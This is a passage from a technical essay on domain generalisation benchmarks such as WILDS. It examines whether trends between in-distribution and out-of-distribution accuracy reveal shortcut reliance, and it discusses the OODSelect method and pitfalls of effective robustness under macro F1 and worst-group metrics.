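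Researchers use domain generalisation benchmarks to find out whether a method avoids such shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that a benchmark can show this only if relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy on the test data. Models that rely on it would then have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, so there couldn't be a strong positive trend. They therefore call a benchmark with a strong positive trend misspecified, because it doesn't test for shortcuts. For a benchmark to test for them, the misleading correlation has to reverse in the test data, or at least become weak enough, according to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*.

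If conditions change only slightly between familiar and new cameras, a benchmark can still reward a model for using a shortcut. In a hypothetical example, Model A classifies photos by the animal and is right 75% of the time at every camera. Model B uses only the background, which gives the right answer for 90% of photos at familiar cameras. If the background still gives the right answer for 80% of photos at new cameras, Model B's accuracy drops ten points but remains higher than Model A's. If the figure falls to 50%, Model A wins by 25 points.

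Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS still show the positive trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They advise researchers not to average results over datasets and to prefer benchmarks without this trend. By this standard, the results of Miller and colleagues are strong evidence against FMoW and, for pretrained models, against iWildCam, but not against Camelyon17, where there was no precise trend. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen's team found spurious correlations to be a concern for language models too, on CivilComments.

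The paper on inverse correlations calls the training objective "misspecified" when the line falls, meaning that minimising the average training loss is the wrong goal. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues use the word for benchmarks, and they take a rising line to mean that the benchmark is the wrong test.

Their argument is sound for their purpose, but WILDS has a wider one. Anyone who uses an FMoW model to map land use in Africa needs to know how badly it performs on recent images, whether or not a shortcut is the cause. In the example with the two models, someone whose new cameras resemble the 80% case should choose Model B.

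A positive trend is also weaker evidence about shortcuts than the argument requires, because it describes differences between models, and the loss of accuracy under the shift can be common to all of them. If 66 networks all rely on backgrounds to about the same degree, each loses accuracy at new cameras, but those that recognise animals better are still more accurate at both the old cameras and the new ones. The trend is then positive even though relying on backgrounds greatly reduces accuracy at new cameras. A method that ignored backgrounds would appear well above the curve on such a benchmark.

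A missing or negative trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy labels and irrelevant features can together be enough to make this correlation negative. Camelyon17's test patches come from only nine patients, which could scatter the scores for reasons unrelated to stain colour.

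The advice to prefer benchmarks without a trend between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy also conflicts with the use of effective robustness, which is measured relative to that trend. On Camelyon17, scoring ten points above a fitted line is very weak evidence of robustness, because models with equal ID accuracy differ widely in their accuracy at the test hospital.

### Falling trends inside rising ones

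Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for shortcuts within benchmarks that have a positive trend overall. Their method, OODSelect, records which OOD examples each of several hundred or thousand models gets right. It then searches for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which ID and OOD accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible. Each example $j$ has a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the search minimises

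$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples. These are the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower in the data from WILDS:

| Data | Models | All OOD examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, "hospital 4" | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
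| Camelyon17, "hospital 5" | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |

Both hospitals in the table have far more patches than the official validation and test hospitals, so WILDS apparently uses them for training. That may be why there is a positive trend in the full data here, while Miller and colleagues found no precise trend.

Because a search for negative correlations will tend to find some, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the final correlations on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples, so the method does not just collect difficult or mislabelled cases. In a test on chest X-rays, they used different families of networks for the search and the final measurement, and the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

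It is harder to say what the subsets have in common. A change in how often models answer "tumour" could produce a falling trend without any interesting shortcut. If models with better ID accuracy give that answer more often at a new hospital, they get more tumour patches right and more normal patches wrong, so a subset made up mostly of normal patches would show a negative correlation. This does not explain the chest X-ray result, because 39% of images in the subset had no finding, compared with 38% overall. For tissue patches, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little background information to interpret the selection.

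The OODSelect paper also discusses the opposing view that a correlation is not spurious if it helps on the OOD data as a whole. It responds that a stereotype linking gender and occupation may hold on average in both the training and the test data, but a model that uses it will still fail the people it does not fit. WILDS scores CivilComments by its worst group for the same reason. However, a moderator can look up which comments mention Muslims, whereas nobody can tell in advance whether a new tissue patch belongs to a subset found by OODSelect.

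### Macro F1 and worst-group scores

The bell-curve model explains why in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fall along a line on the probit scale. No similar derivation supports using that scale for macro F1, which averages a ratio computed for each class. One can still fit a curve to macro F1 scores, since all the models are evaluated on the same two test sets, but how far a model lies above the curve may have nothing to do with the distribution shift.

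The ID and OOD sets for iWildCam may contain different species. Suppose that 20 of the 80 species in an OOD set are missing from the ID set, and that a new method raises F1 on those 20 by 10 points at both familiar and new cameras. The OOD score rises by 2.5 points. The ID score doesn't change, because the ID set has no photos of these species, so the method appears to have gained 2.5 points of effective robustness. Averaging F1 only over the species found in both sets would remove this error.

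Worst-region accuracy on FMoW has a similar problem, even though its trend is the tightest of the WILDS datasets that Miller and colleagues tested. For the official ERM baseline, the worst region is Europe in the ID test set (58.4%) and Africa in the OOD test set (32.3%). If a method raised accuracy in Africa by six points in both periods and changed nothing else, the ID score would stay at 58.4% and the OOD score would rise to 38.3%. The plot would show six points of effective robustness, although accuracy in Africa had risen just as much on the older images. Using a separate curve for each region would avoid this.

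On CivilComments, where the average accuracy over all comments serves as the ID score, Group DRO has a lower average than ERM but a much higher worst-group accuracy, so it lies above any rising curve through ERM's scores. This is a real gain for the worst group, but it comes from weighting the groups differently. The paper on inverse correlations cites work on subpopulation shifts in which the relationship between groups' accuracies was nonlinear and changed from negative to positive at some point.

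For several other datasets, the official comparison does not provide a suitable ID score. Effective robustness needs the ID and OOD scores of the same model, but mixed-to-test comparisons and the random split for OGB-MolPCBA take the ID score from a second model. Amazon's 10th percentile score changes in steps too large to show most differences between methods. PovertyMap's correlations can be negative, and the probit is undefined for negative values.

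Other work tries to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from unlabelled test data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compare the model's predictions with a blend of those predictions and CLIP's, and treat close agreement as a sign that the model is right. Across test sets that include FMoW, their estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method. Errors of that size would obscure most of the differences between methods on WILDS. The method also gives a single estimate for all images, so it could easily miss a failure confined to one region, such as Africa in FMoW.
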